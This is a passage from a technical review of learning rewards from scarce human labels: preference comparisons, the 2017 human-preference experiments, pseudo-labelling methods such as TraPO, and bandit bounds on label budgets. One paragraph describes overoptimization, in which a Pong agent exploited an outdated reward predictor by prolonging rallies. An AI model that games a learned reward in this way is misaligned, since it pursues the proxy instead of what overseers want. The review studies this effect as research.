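A predictor can estimate an episode's total reward directly, or it can estimate a reward for each step and add them up. Per-step rewards make the policy easier to train. If a robot drops a cup at step 40 of 400, a per-step predictor can assign the penalty to that step, whereas with only a low total, the learning algorithm has to work out which of the 400 actions caused it. But a label on a whole episode doesn't show how to divide the total among the steps. If one of two steps is worth 1 and the other 0, the total is the same whichever step is worth 1, and only other episodes, in which those steps occur apart, can show which it is. A per-step predictor also misses anything that depends on the history, such as a rule against cleaning the same room twice, unless its input includes that history. Whole-episode prediction suits tasks such as mathematics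 problems, where only the final answer counts.

The overseer, for their part, can give a score or say which of two pieces of behaviour is better. People often find the comparison easier to make consistently. To fit a reward predictor to comparisons, the designers need a rule that converts rewards into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that A is preferred to B = exp(total reward of A) / [ exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B) ]

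The difference between two clips' total predicted rewards gives the chance that a person chooses one over the other, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the predictor gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the predictor to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

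Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves the preference probability unchanged when the two clips have the same length. Such a constant is harmless if all episodes are equally long. Otherwise, a constant bonus per step encourages the agent to prolong an episode, and a constant penalty encourages it to finish early. A comparison also doesn't give the true reward R for either clip, so a developer who collects only comparisons cannot compute the error R − f that the corrected estimate requires.

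### The 2017 experiments with human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) was the first large demonstration of the loop. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human judgements, but on much simpler tasks and often with hand-designed features. The 2017 experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. In each, the agent learned the goal only from people who watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also call a tie. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the experimenters discarded the pair.

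*Concrete Problems* had suggested Atari as a test in which the agent could learn to read the score on the screen. The 2017 team instead blacked out the score in all seven games, so the predictor had to infer progress from the play itself. Many simulated robot tasks also end the episode when the robot falls over, which gives the learner information about the goal, so the team made every episode continue after a fall.

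The predictor was an ensemble that averaged the outputs of three neural networks, each trained separately on a different random resample of the comparisons. The fitting procedure assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives every choice a probability of at least 5%. Without that assumption, the Bradley-Terry model assigns almost no probability to someone choosing an option with a much lower reward, so a single mistake by a rater could distort the predictor badly.

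On the robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward, although its training was less stable. The team also simulated a rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these simulated comparisons, the agent did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave more guidance along the way because it tended to credit any behaviour that usually preceded success. Finn and colleagues had offered a similar explanation when their method beat an agent that saw the true reward everywhere. Human raters were between 50% and 100% as efficient as the simulated rater, except on the four-legged walker task, where they did better because they were instructed to favour a robot that stood upright.

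The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the agent matched or came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it eventually came near that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved substantially but never caught up. Human raters supplied 5,500 comparisons per game, and on most games these gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of simulated comparisons. On Qbert, the agent never beat the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human feedback than with the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

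The Atari runs account for the paper's best-known figure, that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A run lasted 50 million timesteps of four frames each, or about 930 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Even if every clip were two seconds long, 5,500 pairs of clips would show about six hours of play, or 0.7% of the run.

The team then trained behaviours that had no existing score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A simulated cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing Enduro learned to keep its car level with other cars from about 1,300.

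Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, because 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computation for one run cost about $25. That conclusion depends on the average comparison taking three to five seconds. If each label were an hour-long inspection, as in the original proposal, 5,500 of them would occupy one person for nearly three working years. The experiments show that a predictor can substitute for true feedback when it is rare, but they used cheap feedback on tasks that a non-expert could judge at a glance.

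### What happened when parts were removed

The team also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. In the most revealing test, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, so the predictor never received labels on later behaviour. The predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the policy that maximized this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Presumably, the early clips contained no evidence that such a rally was worth less than a winning shot. This result is the clearest experimental support for step 5 of the loop and an early example of overoptimization, in which predicted reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

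The standard method drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three networks disagreed most. Another test replaced this rule with random choice, which improved the results on some tasks, although it was expected to waste labels. Christiano and colleagues had called the rule a crude approximation, since disagreement measures only roughly how much an answer would improve the predictor.

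The team also fitted the predictor to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes their exact values hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. So comparisons are useful partly because the predictor doesn't have to match exact reward values, in addition to being easier for people to give.

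Comparing single frames instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of comparisons, though the team tried this only on the robotics tasks. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand the situation in even a very short clip, but for longer clips, the time they needed grew roughly in line with clip length. The team therefore chose the shortest clip length for which this was true. One of the two remaining tests replaced the ensemble with a single network and random queries, and the other removed a penalty against overfitting. Both the ensemble and the penalty had helped in early experiments.

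Labelling behaviour as it appears cannot help with behaviour the agent never discovers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) dealt with this by adding recordings of expert play. The agent first imitated the expert, then improved on what it had copied using a reward model trained on both the recordings and human comparisons. This worked on games that require long exploration before any reward, including Montezuma's Revenge.

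### Using unlabelled episodes to improve the predictor

In the 2017 experiments, the unlabelled episodes trained only the policy. They can also train the predictor through self-training. The designers fit a first predictor to the labelled episodes, use it to estimate the missing labels, and refit it on the true labels and these estimates together. The estimates are called pseudo-labels.

Training on pseudo-labels, which are the predictor's own guesses at the reward, assumes that confident guesses are usually right and that similar episodes deserve similar rewards. These labels contain no new observations of the true reward, but they can extend what the predictor has already learned. For example, if it is confident that one office is cleaner than another, training on that judgement extends it to offices that look similar. The predictor improves when the assumption holds, but when it fails,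 refitting makes the predictor more certain of its mistakes. Most methods therefore try to keep only the trustworthy guesses.

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) filtered pseudo-labels in the offline setting, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The method trained an ensemble of three reward models on only 100 labelled comparisons, then used a learned simulator to generate new pairs of clips, which the ensemble labelled. It kept a pair only if the ensemble's average probability for the chosen clip exceeded a threshold (0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task) and the standard deviation of the three models' probabilities was below another (0.05 or 0.08).

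Liu and colleagues also proved a bound that shows what filtering is for. If a fraction η of the pseudo-labels is wrong and no single example can contribute more than Ω to the loss, then with high probability

loss on new pairs ≤ loss on training pairs + η × Ω + a term for the predictor's flexibility + a term that shrinks as pairs are added

More unlabelled pairs reduce the last term but do not change η × Ω, so improving the predictor requires both more pseudo-labels and fewer errors among them.

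In the experiments, the filter reduced η only slightly. Across three tasks with a simulated robot hand, pseudo-labels were 85.4% accurate without it and 87.4% accurate with it. (Improvements of 4.5%, 2.8% and 6.9% on the three tasks are given in the paper's text, but its table shows gains of 0.5, 3.4 and 1.9 points.) The weakness of ensemble agreement is that all three models learn from the same 100 comparisons. If none of those comparisons involves dirt under a rug, all three will probably make the same mistake about it, and the pair will pass both tests.

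The effect on the trained policies varied with the learning algorithm. The table shows average scores on six sets of recorded walking and running behaviour, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. CQL and IQL are standard offline algorithms.

| Labels used to train the predictor | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| 100 comparisons plus filtered pseudo-labels | 64.4 | 66.4 |
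| 2,000 comparisons | 64.5 | 77.9 |

In the CQL column, pseudo-labels appear to replace 1,900 comparisons, but about 70% of the average gain comes from one of the six datasets, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18 between runs. With IQL, the pseudo-labels closed only 1.2 points of a gap of almost 13. On the robot-hand tasks, they added 2 points with CQL and 4 with IQL, and the IQL score passed that of the predictor trained on 2,000 comparisons. Using 20 comparisons instead of 100 lowered the CQL average in the table by less than a point. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the rewards in these tasks, so the savings may not carry over to rewards that are harder to learn.

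### Predictors for a robot arm

An earlier study, *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020), filled in missing labels with a much cruder rule. It used about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as placing an object in a box or stacking a toy banana. The reward was 1 at steps where the task was solved and 0 otherwise, and the predictor had to recognize success from camera images.

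One study compared labels on each step with labels on whole episodes. For the per-step labels, between 16 and 47 successful episodes per task were labelled at every step. A predictor trained only on these episodes gave erratic results, and the resulting policy sometimes did no better than one that simply copied them. A second predictor was also trained on the unlabelled episodes, with every step in them treated as a failure, and it produced policies that came close to those trained on the true reward. The first predictor rarely reached that level even with eight times as many labels, while the second did about as well with the original number as with eight times as many.

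Treating every unlabelled step as a failure works for two reasons, even though many unlabelled episodes succeed. First, each recording stopped 20 steps after success, so even a successful episode contains few mislabelled steps. Second, the errors lower the predicted reward for successes but leave it well above that for failures. Suppose that success images make up 5% of both the labelled and the unlabelled steps, and that the two sets count equally in training. Each kind of success image then has a target of 1 as often as 0, so the predictor learns to output about 0.5. Failure images always have a target of 0, so their prediction stays near 0. This second reason holds only if the labelled successes resemble the unlabelled ones. The predictor would treat a way of succeeding that appears only in unlabelled episodes as a failure.

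The whole-episode version used more episodes with less information about each. Konyushkova and colleagues used the simulator's true reward to pick out 181 to 371 successful episodes per task, but the labels did not show when success occurred. They assumed that it came after a fixed point in the episode and fitted a predictor to that guess. To refine this, they split the data in half, trained a predictor on each half, and used each one's predictions as labels for the other half. The split prevents a predictor from memorising its own guesses, much as cross-fitting does for the corrected estimate. Policies trained with 200 to 300 such episodes were about as good as those trained with per-step labels.

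The study also compared how accurately each predictor separated success from failure with how well the resulting policy performed. Very accurate predictors reliably led to good policies, but some inaccurate ones did too, especially on the insertion task. An inaccurate predictor can still be useful if, for example, its errors affect good and bad actions alike, because the ranking of those actions doesn't change.

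This tolerance came partly from the learning algorithm. The main experiments used critic-regularized regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. A wrong reward can make it imitate the wrong recordings, but it stays close to what the robot has already done. The team also gave one of the learned rewards to D4PG, an algorithm that does not imitate recorded actions in this way. D4PG failed to learn any useful policy, although it had learned something on all four tasks with the true reward. The policies in the Pong experiment were not held close to recorded actions either, so training could push them toward whatever behavior the predictor overrated.

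Konyushkova and colleagues annotated another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between candidate predictors, more than the 16 to 47 they used to train the per-step predictor. A developer who counts only the training labels will therefore underestimate how much annotation is needed.

### Majority votes as pseudo-labels

Language models offer another source of pseudo-labels, because they can attempt the same problem many times. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on problems whose answers a program can check against a known solution. The known solution is the label. Unlike an overseer's evaluation of a single episode, it can be used to check every later attempt at the problem with little computation, so each problem needs only one label, however many attempts the model makes.

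When the correct answer to a problem is unknown, the model's most common answer can serve as a pseudo-label. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, answering 12 in five attempts and 15 in three. Majority voting rewards the five attempts that gave 12. If the correct answer is 15, the update makes the model less likely to get the problem right, and it may answer 12 in six of the next eight attempts. With no true labels to interrupt this process, the model's accuracy can eventually collapse.

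*TraPO*, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Ant Group released in December 2025, tries to identify which majority votes are reliable. It starts from the finding that simply adding unlabelled problems helps very little. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests. Training on 1,000 labelled problems alone gave 39.4%. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with rewards based on the model's own confidence raised this to 40.0% at best, while using majority voting for the rewards lowered it to 39.2%.

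After each run through the training data, the method records every problem's pass rate, which is the share of attempts that give the right answer or, if the problem is unlabelled, the share that match the majority answer.

1. For the first few passes, only labelled problems change the model, while the unlabelled ones build up a history.
2. The method averages the pass-rate histories of the labelled problems and measures how closely each unlabelled history resembles that average.
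3. It trains on the majority answers of the 10% of unlabelled problems with the most similar histories, and of any others whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
4. The histories of the chosen problems join the average, and the comparison repeats on the next pass.

If a model is really learning to solve a problem, its improvement should follow the same pattern as on problems whose answers it can check. The pattern may differ when the model agrees with itself for bad reasons. Measured against the true answers, accuracy was more than 40 points higher on the tenth of problems whose pattern most resembled that of the checkable problems than on the tenth that resembled it least.

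The published similarity measure is puzzling. It is the cosine of the angle between two histories, which is never negative because pass rates are never negative, and it is high for almost any pair. A history that rises through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and one that falls through the same values have a similarity of 0.67. That is above the threshold of 0.5 used for the main result, so by this formula the threshold should exclude almost nothing. Yet the reported accuracy was three points higher with a threshold of 0.5 than with one of 0.1. The code may therefore differ from the formula, and anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should check the code.

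With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO reached 42.6%. The best label-free method reached 38.3% after training on 45,000 problems, and a model trained on 4,000 labelled problems reached 43.1%. So TraPO recovered most of the benefit of labelling the other 3,000. Its selection of unlabelled problems seems to be responsible. When the team kept 30% of them, random selection gave 39.7%, selection by the model's confidence gave 40.5%, and selection by pass-rate history gave 41.8%.

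The gain is sensitive to the settings. Raising the share of problems selected from 10% to 50% cut accuracy to 38.5%, below the result of training on the labels alone, and shortening the initial training on labels to two passes cut it to 39.2%. The team reported these variations on the same tests as the main result. A developer with few labels would have to find good settings without those tests, or use more labels to find them.

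### Does TraPO beat full supervision?

The paper's boldest claim is that TraPO, with 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, outperforms a model trained on 45,000 labelled ones "on all benchmarks". Its own table contradicts this:

| Test | TraPO, 4,000 labels | Full supervision, 45,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| AMC | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| MATH-500 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
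| Minerva | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 48.3 | 46.8 |
| Average | 45.6 | 45.5 |

TraPO was ahead on three of the six mathematics tests, behind on two and level on one, and the averages differed by 0.1 points. In three runs of the smaller experiment, each with the data in a different order, the average varied by about 0.4 points, so the difference is well within the noise. TraPO had a larger lead on three tests of science and general knowledge, averaging 59.7% against 57.3%.

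The comparison is also not fully matched. The paper credits the 45,000-label result to earlier work by Jianhao Yan and colleagues. The TraPO team used the same code and validation set, so the two runs are similar, but the team did not train them side by side. More importantly, the smaller dataset probably received more training per problem. By the paper's timings, supervised training took about 200 GPU-hours on 4,000 problems and 456 on 45,000, or roughly five times as long per problem on the smaller set. The team notes that many passes over a small, well-chosen dataset can beat fewer passes over a large one. Some of the apparent benefit of the unlabelled problems could therefore come from longer training.

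TraPO saves labels but not computing time compared with full supervision on a dataset of the same size. With 4,000 problems, TraPO took about 26 hours on eight GPUs and full supervision took about 25. The times are similar because the model has to attempt every unlabelled problem, even those the filter discards.

A less dramatic result from the same paper is better evidence that unlabelled problems help. With 2,000 labelled and 14,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO averaged 44.1%, a point above the model trained on 4,000 labelled problems alone. But TraPO still had four times as many problems to practise on. The comparison lacks a control model trained on all 16,000 problems with their answers for the same number of passes, which would show how much accuracy is lost when 14,000 of them are unlabelled.

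The gains were smaller with other models and data. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects, TraPO averaged 20.7%, against 19.6% for the best simple mixture and 20.2% for full supervision. On a second mathematics dataset, it scored 1.5 points above the best simple mixture and 1.2 points below full supervision. The team found that TraPO helped most where training on labelled problems already worked well, and recommends it mainly for those cases.

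All these figures come from the method's developers, who have published their code. To test the main claim, a replication would need to rerun the 45,000-label baseline, give both methods the same number of passes, and repeat each run often enough to detect a difference of less than half a point.

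## How many labels are needed

The label counts reported so far, from 20 comparisons to 45,000 checked problems, are specific to particular tasks and predictors. To find the minimum number of labels any learner would need, theorists usually start with the bandit problem, in which each round is an episode with a single decision. Here the learner chooses among A actions in each of T rounds, and it sees a round's reward only if it uses one of its B labels on that round.

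### What a fixed budget can buy

Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. Whatever the learner does, there is some bandit problem, with rewards between 0 and 1, on which its expected regret is at least

(1/140) × the smaller of T × √(A/B) and T

The square root comes from how precisely B labels can measure the rewards of A actions. If the labels are shared equally, each action gets B/A of them, and an average of that many noisy rewards is typically off by about √(A/B). If one action beats another by less than this, the labels can't reliably show which is better. The learner may then pick the worse one in most of the T rounds and lose up to √(A/B) each time. The bound still holds if the learner can use more than B labels on some runs, as long as it uses no more than B on average.

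The factor 1/140 comes from the method of proof, so the bound shows how regret scales but doesn't predict its size. If the learner labels a fraction p of the rounds, then B = pT and the bound scales as √(AT/p). Labelling every round gives √(AT), the usual rate for bandits, and labelling only 1% of rounds makes this ten times larger. With ten actions, a million rounds and the constant set to 1, regret rises from about 3,200 to 32,000, or from 0.3% to 3.2% of the highest possible reward.

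At a fixed label rate, the average loss per round shrinks as the run gets longer, but with A actions and a fixed budget of B labels it stays near √(A/B), however many unlabelled rounds follow. Keeping the average loss to at most ε therefore takes about A/ε² labels. With ten actions, a loss of 0.01 takes about 100,000 labels, and a loss of 0.005 takes about 400,000.

These figures assume that an unlabelled round contains no information about reward. By the ρ² rule given earlier, even plentiful predictions from a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 to the true reward would cut the loss by only 40%. The loss would still fall only in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of labels.

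More informative labels can change the rate at which regret falls. In Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, the learner can ask which action is best before it acts, in up to k of T rounds. If it receives feedback only in those k rounds, its regret is of order T/√k for small k, but falls to T²/k² once k exceeds about T^(2/3). With a million rounds and 100,000 questions, the regret is about 100 instead of 3,200. However, the overseer has to know the best action in advance, which is much harder than judging a result. A moderator who decides whether a post is harmful can do this, but an inspector who sees an office only after the robot has cleaned it can't.

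### Paying for each label

Developers more often face a price than a fixed budget. Let each label cost c, in the same units as reward, so that c = 10 means a label costs as much as ten rounds of the largest possible loss. Ignoring constants, the total loss is

c × B + T × √(A/B)

More labels raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives the best number of labels:

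B = (T√A / 2c)^(2/3)

At this point the total is about 1.9 × (cA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and the learner loses exactly twice as much in reward as it spends on labels. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) derived the same balance for a broad class of bandit algorithms and proved that no algorithm can improve on the c^(1/3) × T^(2/3) scaling. They describe the problem as highly relevant to scalable oversight.

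The table applies the formula to ten actions. Because it sets the constants to 1, only the comparisons between rows are informative.

| Price per label (c) | Rounds (T) | Best number of labels | Share of rounds labelled | Spent on labels | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 13,600 | 1.4% | 13,600 | 27,100 |
| 10 | 1 million | 2,900 | 0.29% | 29,200 | 58,500 |
| 100 | 1 million | 630 | 0.063% | 63,000 | 126,000 |
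| 10 | 10 million | 13,600 | 0.14% | 136,000 | 271,000 |

If the price of a label rises tenfold, the best number of labels falls by a factor of only 4.6, and the total loss more than doubles. The best number of labels is 4.6 times as large for a run ten times as long, so the best label rate falls by about half, and no single rate is right for every project even when the price of a label stays the same.

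The exponent 2/3 is worse than the 1/2 of ordinary bandits. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2016 workshop) explains why. Suppose two actions differ in average reward by a gap g. Telling them apart takes about 1/g² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse action loses only g, so the comparison loses about 1/g in total. When each label instead subtracts a fixed amount c from the agent's reward, the comparison loses about c/g², which grows faster as the actions become more similar.

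The learner can also skip the comparison and pick one action blindly, which risks losing g in every round, or Tg in total. Comparing is worthwhile only if c/g² is less than Tg, so g must exceed (c/T)^(1/3). The worst case is a gap close to that threshold, where both options lose about c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With no charge for labels, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1/√T and a worst case of √T. One of Tucker and colleagues' algorithms stops requesting labels once every gap that is still plausible is below the threshold at which measuring it is worthwhile.

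The same rate had already appeared in a harsher setting. Seldin and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, let an adversary choose the rewards, but also let the learner buy the reward of any action, including ones it did not take. Their algorithm has worst-case regret of order

(cA ln A)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √(T ln A)

and they proved that this can't be improved beyond logarithmic factors. The second term is what remains when labels are free and the learner can see everything.

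These are worst cases, in which the gap between the actions' average rewards shrinks as the run gets longer. If the gap is fixed, the learner can eventually be confident of the best action and almost stop requesting labels. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, gave the first algorithm for priced labels that keeps the T^(2/3) guarantee against an adversary and whose regret grows only logarithmically with T when rewards come from fixed distributions.

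Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, extended this to decisions that depend on a context, such as which user is visiting a site. They describe each context by d numbers and assume that an action's average reward is a weighted sum of them. The worst-case regret becomes (cAd)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so each label helps less when the context is described by more numbers. With fixed reward distributions and a clear best action in every context, regret again grows roughly logarithmically. The guarantees assume that the learner knows exactly how often each context occurs, which a real recommendation system would have to estimate.

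*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) examines how many labels a learner needs when the gap between actions is fixed. If one action is strictly best, about ln T/g² labels per action are enough, where T is the number of rounds and g is the gap to the runner-up. Over a million rounds, this is roughly 1,400 labels per action for a gap of 0.1 and 140,000 for a gap of 0.01. If two actions tie for best, the number has to grow faster than ln T, because no finite set of labels can rule out a tiny difference between them. A tie is harmless in an ordinary bandit, since either choice is optimal, but a learner with scarce labels can waste much of its label budget trying to break it.

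A penalty for each label also requires the designers to express the burden of labelling in the same units as reward. Efroni and colleagues object that this is often impossible, so they prefer a hard budget. For example, a recommendation service has no obvious way to weigh users' annoyance at being asked for ratings against recommendation quality, but it can easily decide to ask no more than once a week.

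### When to spend the labels

In a plain bandit, the learner should do all its labelling at the start and then commit to a single action. An unlabelled round teaches it nothing, so if a label was not worth its price in one round, it will not be worth it in the next, when fewer rounds remain to use the information. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proved that this holds even when different actions have different label prices.

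Deciding when to stop requesting labels is harder. One more label rarely changes which action looks best, so a learner that judges each label by its immediate effect will value it near zero and stop too soon. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many labels in a row it would take to overturn the current choice, and keep requesting labels while that many would cost less than some multiple of the expected loss from committing to that choice now.

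The advice to use all the labels early assumes a fixed set of actions, all of which the learner can try at the start. An agent in training has no such set, and its unlabelled episodes also change its policy, so its situation changes between labels. The advice therefore does not necessarily contradict the Pong experiment, where labelling only at the start led to bizarre play.

Efroni and colleagues studied timing in a more general setting, where each round begins with a context and labels become available gradually, with B(t) granted in total by round t. A greedy strategy uses each label as soon as it is available and, in other rounds, acts on a policy picked at random from those used in the labelled rounds. If contexts arrive independently at random and the timetable of labels is set in advance, this strategy matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. But if all the labels arrive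 in the last few rounds, no strategy can do well, because the learner has to guess for nearly the whole run.

Greedy labelling fails when the contexts and the supply of labels are connected. Suppose a cleaning robot has two methods and works on either carpets or hard floors. On a random half of nights, its designers grant it one inspection, which it can use at once or save. An adversary sends the robot to a carpeted office whenever it has just received an inspection and to a hard floor on every other night. A greedy robot uses each inspection at once, so it only inspects its work on carpets. It works on hard floors about half the time without ever learning which method suits them. If it picks the wrong method on half of those nights and loses 1 each time, its regret over T nights is about T/4. Efroni and colleagues proved that a greedy strategy can have at least this much regret whatever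 algorithm it is built on, even though the robot receives a label every two nights on average.

This happens even without malice if labels become available mainly in one kind of situation, for example because the client with the carpeted offices pays for the inspections.

Their remedy, confidence-budget matching, compares what the learner already knows about an action with how many labels it has been granted. The learner keeps a confidence interval for the reward of each action in each context, and it uses a label only if

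width of the interval ≥ α / √B(t)

where α is a constant that depends on the size of the problem and contains a logarithmic factor. In a plain bandit the rule has a simple meaning: label an action only if it has had fewer than about B(t)/A labels so far. Each action has a reserved share of the budget, so the learner can never overspend.

The robot has four combinations of floor and method to learn. Once it has been granted 1,000 inspections, it reserves about 250 for each combination. After it has used the shares for the two carpet combinations, it saves any further inspections granted on carpet nights and uses them on hard floors. Its regret then grows roughly as √T instead of T. The rule also performs as well as greedy labelling when contexts are random, up to logarithmic factors, and the robot does not need to know how many labels will arrive later.

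Confidence-budget matching works only if unused labels can be saved for later. The robot cannot save the time of an inspector who is available only for a particular hour, and Efroni and colleagues leave such expiring budgets to future work. Merlis and colleagues, all three of whom helped develop the rule, criticize it as wasteful because, with a generous budget, it labels every round even after the best action is obvious. They propose an algorithm that needs only a logarithmic number of labels when one action is clearly best.

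### Tasks with many steps

Unlabelled rounds become useful in a task with many steps, because they show the agent how its actions change the situation. Krueger and colleagues point out that the agent can therefore benefit from learning how the environment behaves first and asking about rewards afterwards, when it knows which ones could affect its decisions. It never needs to ask about the reward of a situation that no policy can avoid, such as the opening position in chess.

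Efroni and colleagues quantify this saving for environments with a finite number of states and episodes of H steps, where each label shows the reward of one step. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses H labels per episode. With confidence-budget matching, one label per episode is enough to achieve the same order of worst-case regret. The agent has to visit each state many times anyway to learn what follows each action, and in the worst case this takes so much experience that having fewer labels does not increase the order of the regret.

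The agent needs even fewer labels if the reward is zero almost everywhere. When at most 1% of the combinations of state, action and step can have a non-zero reward, one label per hundred episodes is enough for the same guarantee. The agent must be given an upper limit on this percentage in advance, but it doesn't need to be told which combinations can have a reward.

### A number of labels that does not depend on accuracy

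*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) went further, with a four-step method that completely separates the two kinds of learning.

1. The agent explores with no reward at all. It gives itself a bonus for actions whose consequences it is still unsure of, and it records every episode. This is called reward-free exploration.
2. From the recorded steps, an algorithm picks a small set to ask about. It looks each time for the step on which reward functions that roughly agree about the steps already picked disagree most with one another.
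3. A person marks each chosen step as good or bad, and the algorithm fits a reward predictor to the answers.
4. The agent computes a policy from the recorded episodes and the predicted rewards, without acting in the environment again.

The choice of questions in step 2 doesn't depend on the answers, so the person can answer them all in one sitting. The designers can also reuse the recorded episodes to teach the agent a different task in the same environment, and only have to collect new answers.

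Kong and Yang proved that, with high probability, this produces a policy within ε of the best possible reward using about

H × dim² / Δ²

labels, up to logarithmic factors. H is again the number of steps in an episode, and it appears because the method learns a separate reward function for each step. The term dim measures the complexity of the set of reward functions that the predictor can represent. If the prediction depends on a weighted sum of d known features, dim is at most proportional to d. Δ is the labeller's margin. If every answer is right with a probability of at least 80%, the margin is 0.3, the distance from 80% to a coin flip. With 20 steps, a dim of 10 and a margin of 0.3, the formula gives about 22,000 labels.

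Neither the error ε nor the number of states appears in the formula. Halving the error therefore requires no more labels, but it does require about four times as many unlabelled episodes, because their number grows with 1/ε². Semi-supervised reinforcement learning aims to reduce error in this way, with more unlabelled episodes rather than more labels.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The true reward of each step is binary, either 1 for good or 0 for bad.
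- The predictor's set of functions contains the one that correctly describes the labeller, meaning the true probability of the answer "good" at every step. This condition is called realizability.
- The labeller is right with at least the fixed margin on every step, and the mistakes are independent of one another. Less reliable labellers make the number of labels rise quickly, because the margin enters as a square.
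- The environment either has a limited number of states that the agent can count, or follows a linear model whose features the designers already know.

ε disappears because the reward is binary and the margin is fixed. The predictor estimates the probability that the labeller would call a step good, and the method rounds this estimate to 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.8, estimates of 0.6 and 0.79 give the same reward, because both round to 1. Once every estimate is within the margin of the truth, all the rounded rewards are correct, and more labels would not improve them. Any remaining error in the policy comes from imperfect knowledge of the environment, and unlabelled episodes can reduce that error.

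Kong and Yang tested the method in a small simulated environment. It needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while passive learning, which does not select its questions, needed about 200. To come within 0.01, the method needed about 150 labels and 2,000 steps of experience. In practice, then, the number of labels rose with the accuracy required. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound gives enough labels to get every reward right, and a predictor that gets most of them right can already support a fairly good policy. The bound also seems loose, since the margin Δ in the 150-label example was 0.05, which makes 1/Δ² alone 400, before multiplying by H and dim².

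### Why the two results do not conflict

Efroni and colleagues prove that an average loss of ε requires at least about A/ε² labels, while in Kong and Yang's theorem the number of labels needed does not depend on ε. Both results are correct because they concern different problems.

The main difference is how finely the reward distinguishes between actions. Suppose users approve of one style of advice 70% of the time and another 72% of the time. In the bandit, the reward is the approval itself, so choosing the first style loses 0.02 in every round. Detecting that difference takes thousands of labels. With 4,000 on each style, the gap is only about twice the standard error. In Kong and Yang's setting, both styles have a reward of 1 because the labeller approves of each more than half the time, so the agent loses nothing by picking either. The lower bound relies on hard cases whose gaps are just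 too small to detect within the label budget, and the assumption of a binary reward with a fixed margin excludes those cases.

Merlis and colleagues' result for bandits fits the same pattern. When the gap between actions is fixed, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of T. In all of this work, the agent needs many labels when small differences matter and fairly few when they don't. Which case a real task is closer to depends on what its designers want. Small differences probably don't matter for judging whether a robot broke anything, but they do for judging which of two good answers is slightly better.

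The settings also differ in how much the agent can learn from one label. The bandit's actions are unrelated, so a label on one gives no information about the others. Kong and Yang's predictor generalizes from each label to every step with similar features, and their bound is small only if the reward is simple in terms of those features. If the reward could take any value at each state independently, dim would be at least the number of state-action pairs, so the number of labels would depend on the size of the environment.

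Finally, regret includes the reward lost during learning. Kong and Yang evaluate only the finished policy, so their agent isn't penalized for behaving badly during exploration. That is reasonable in a simulator, but less so for a robot in an office.

### What the bounds leave open for neural networks

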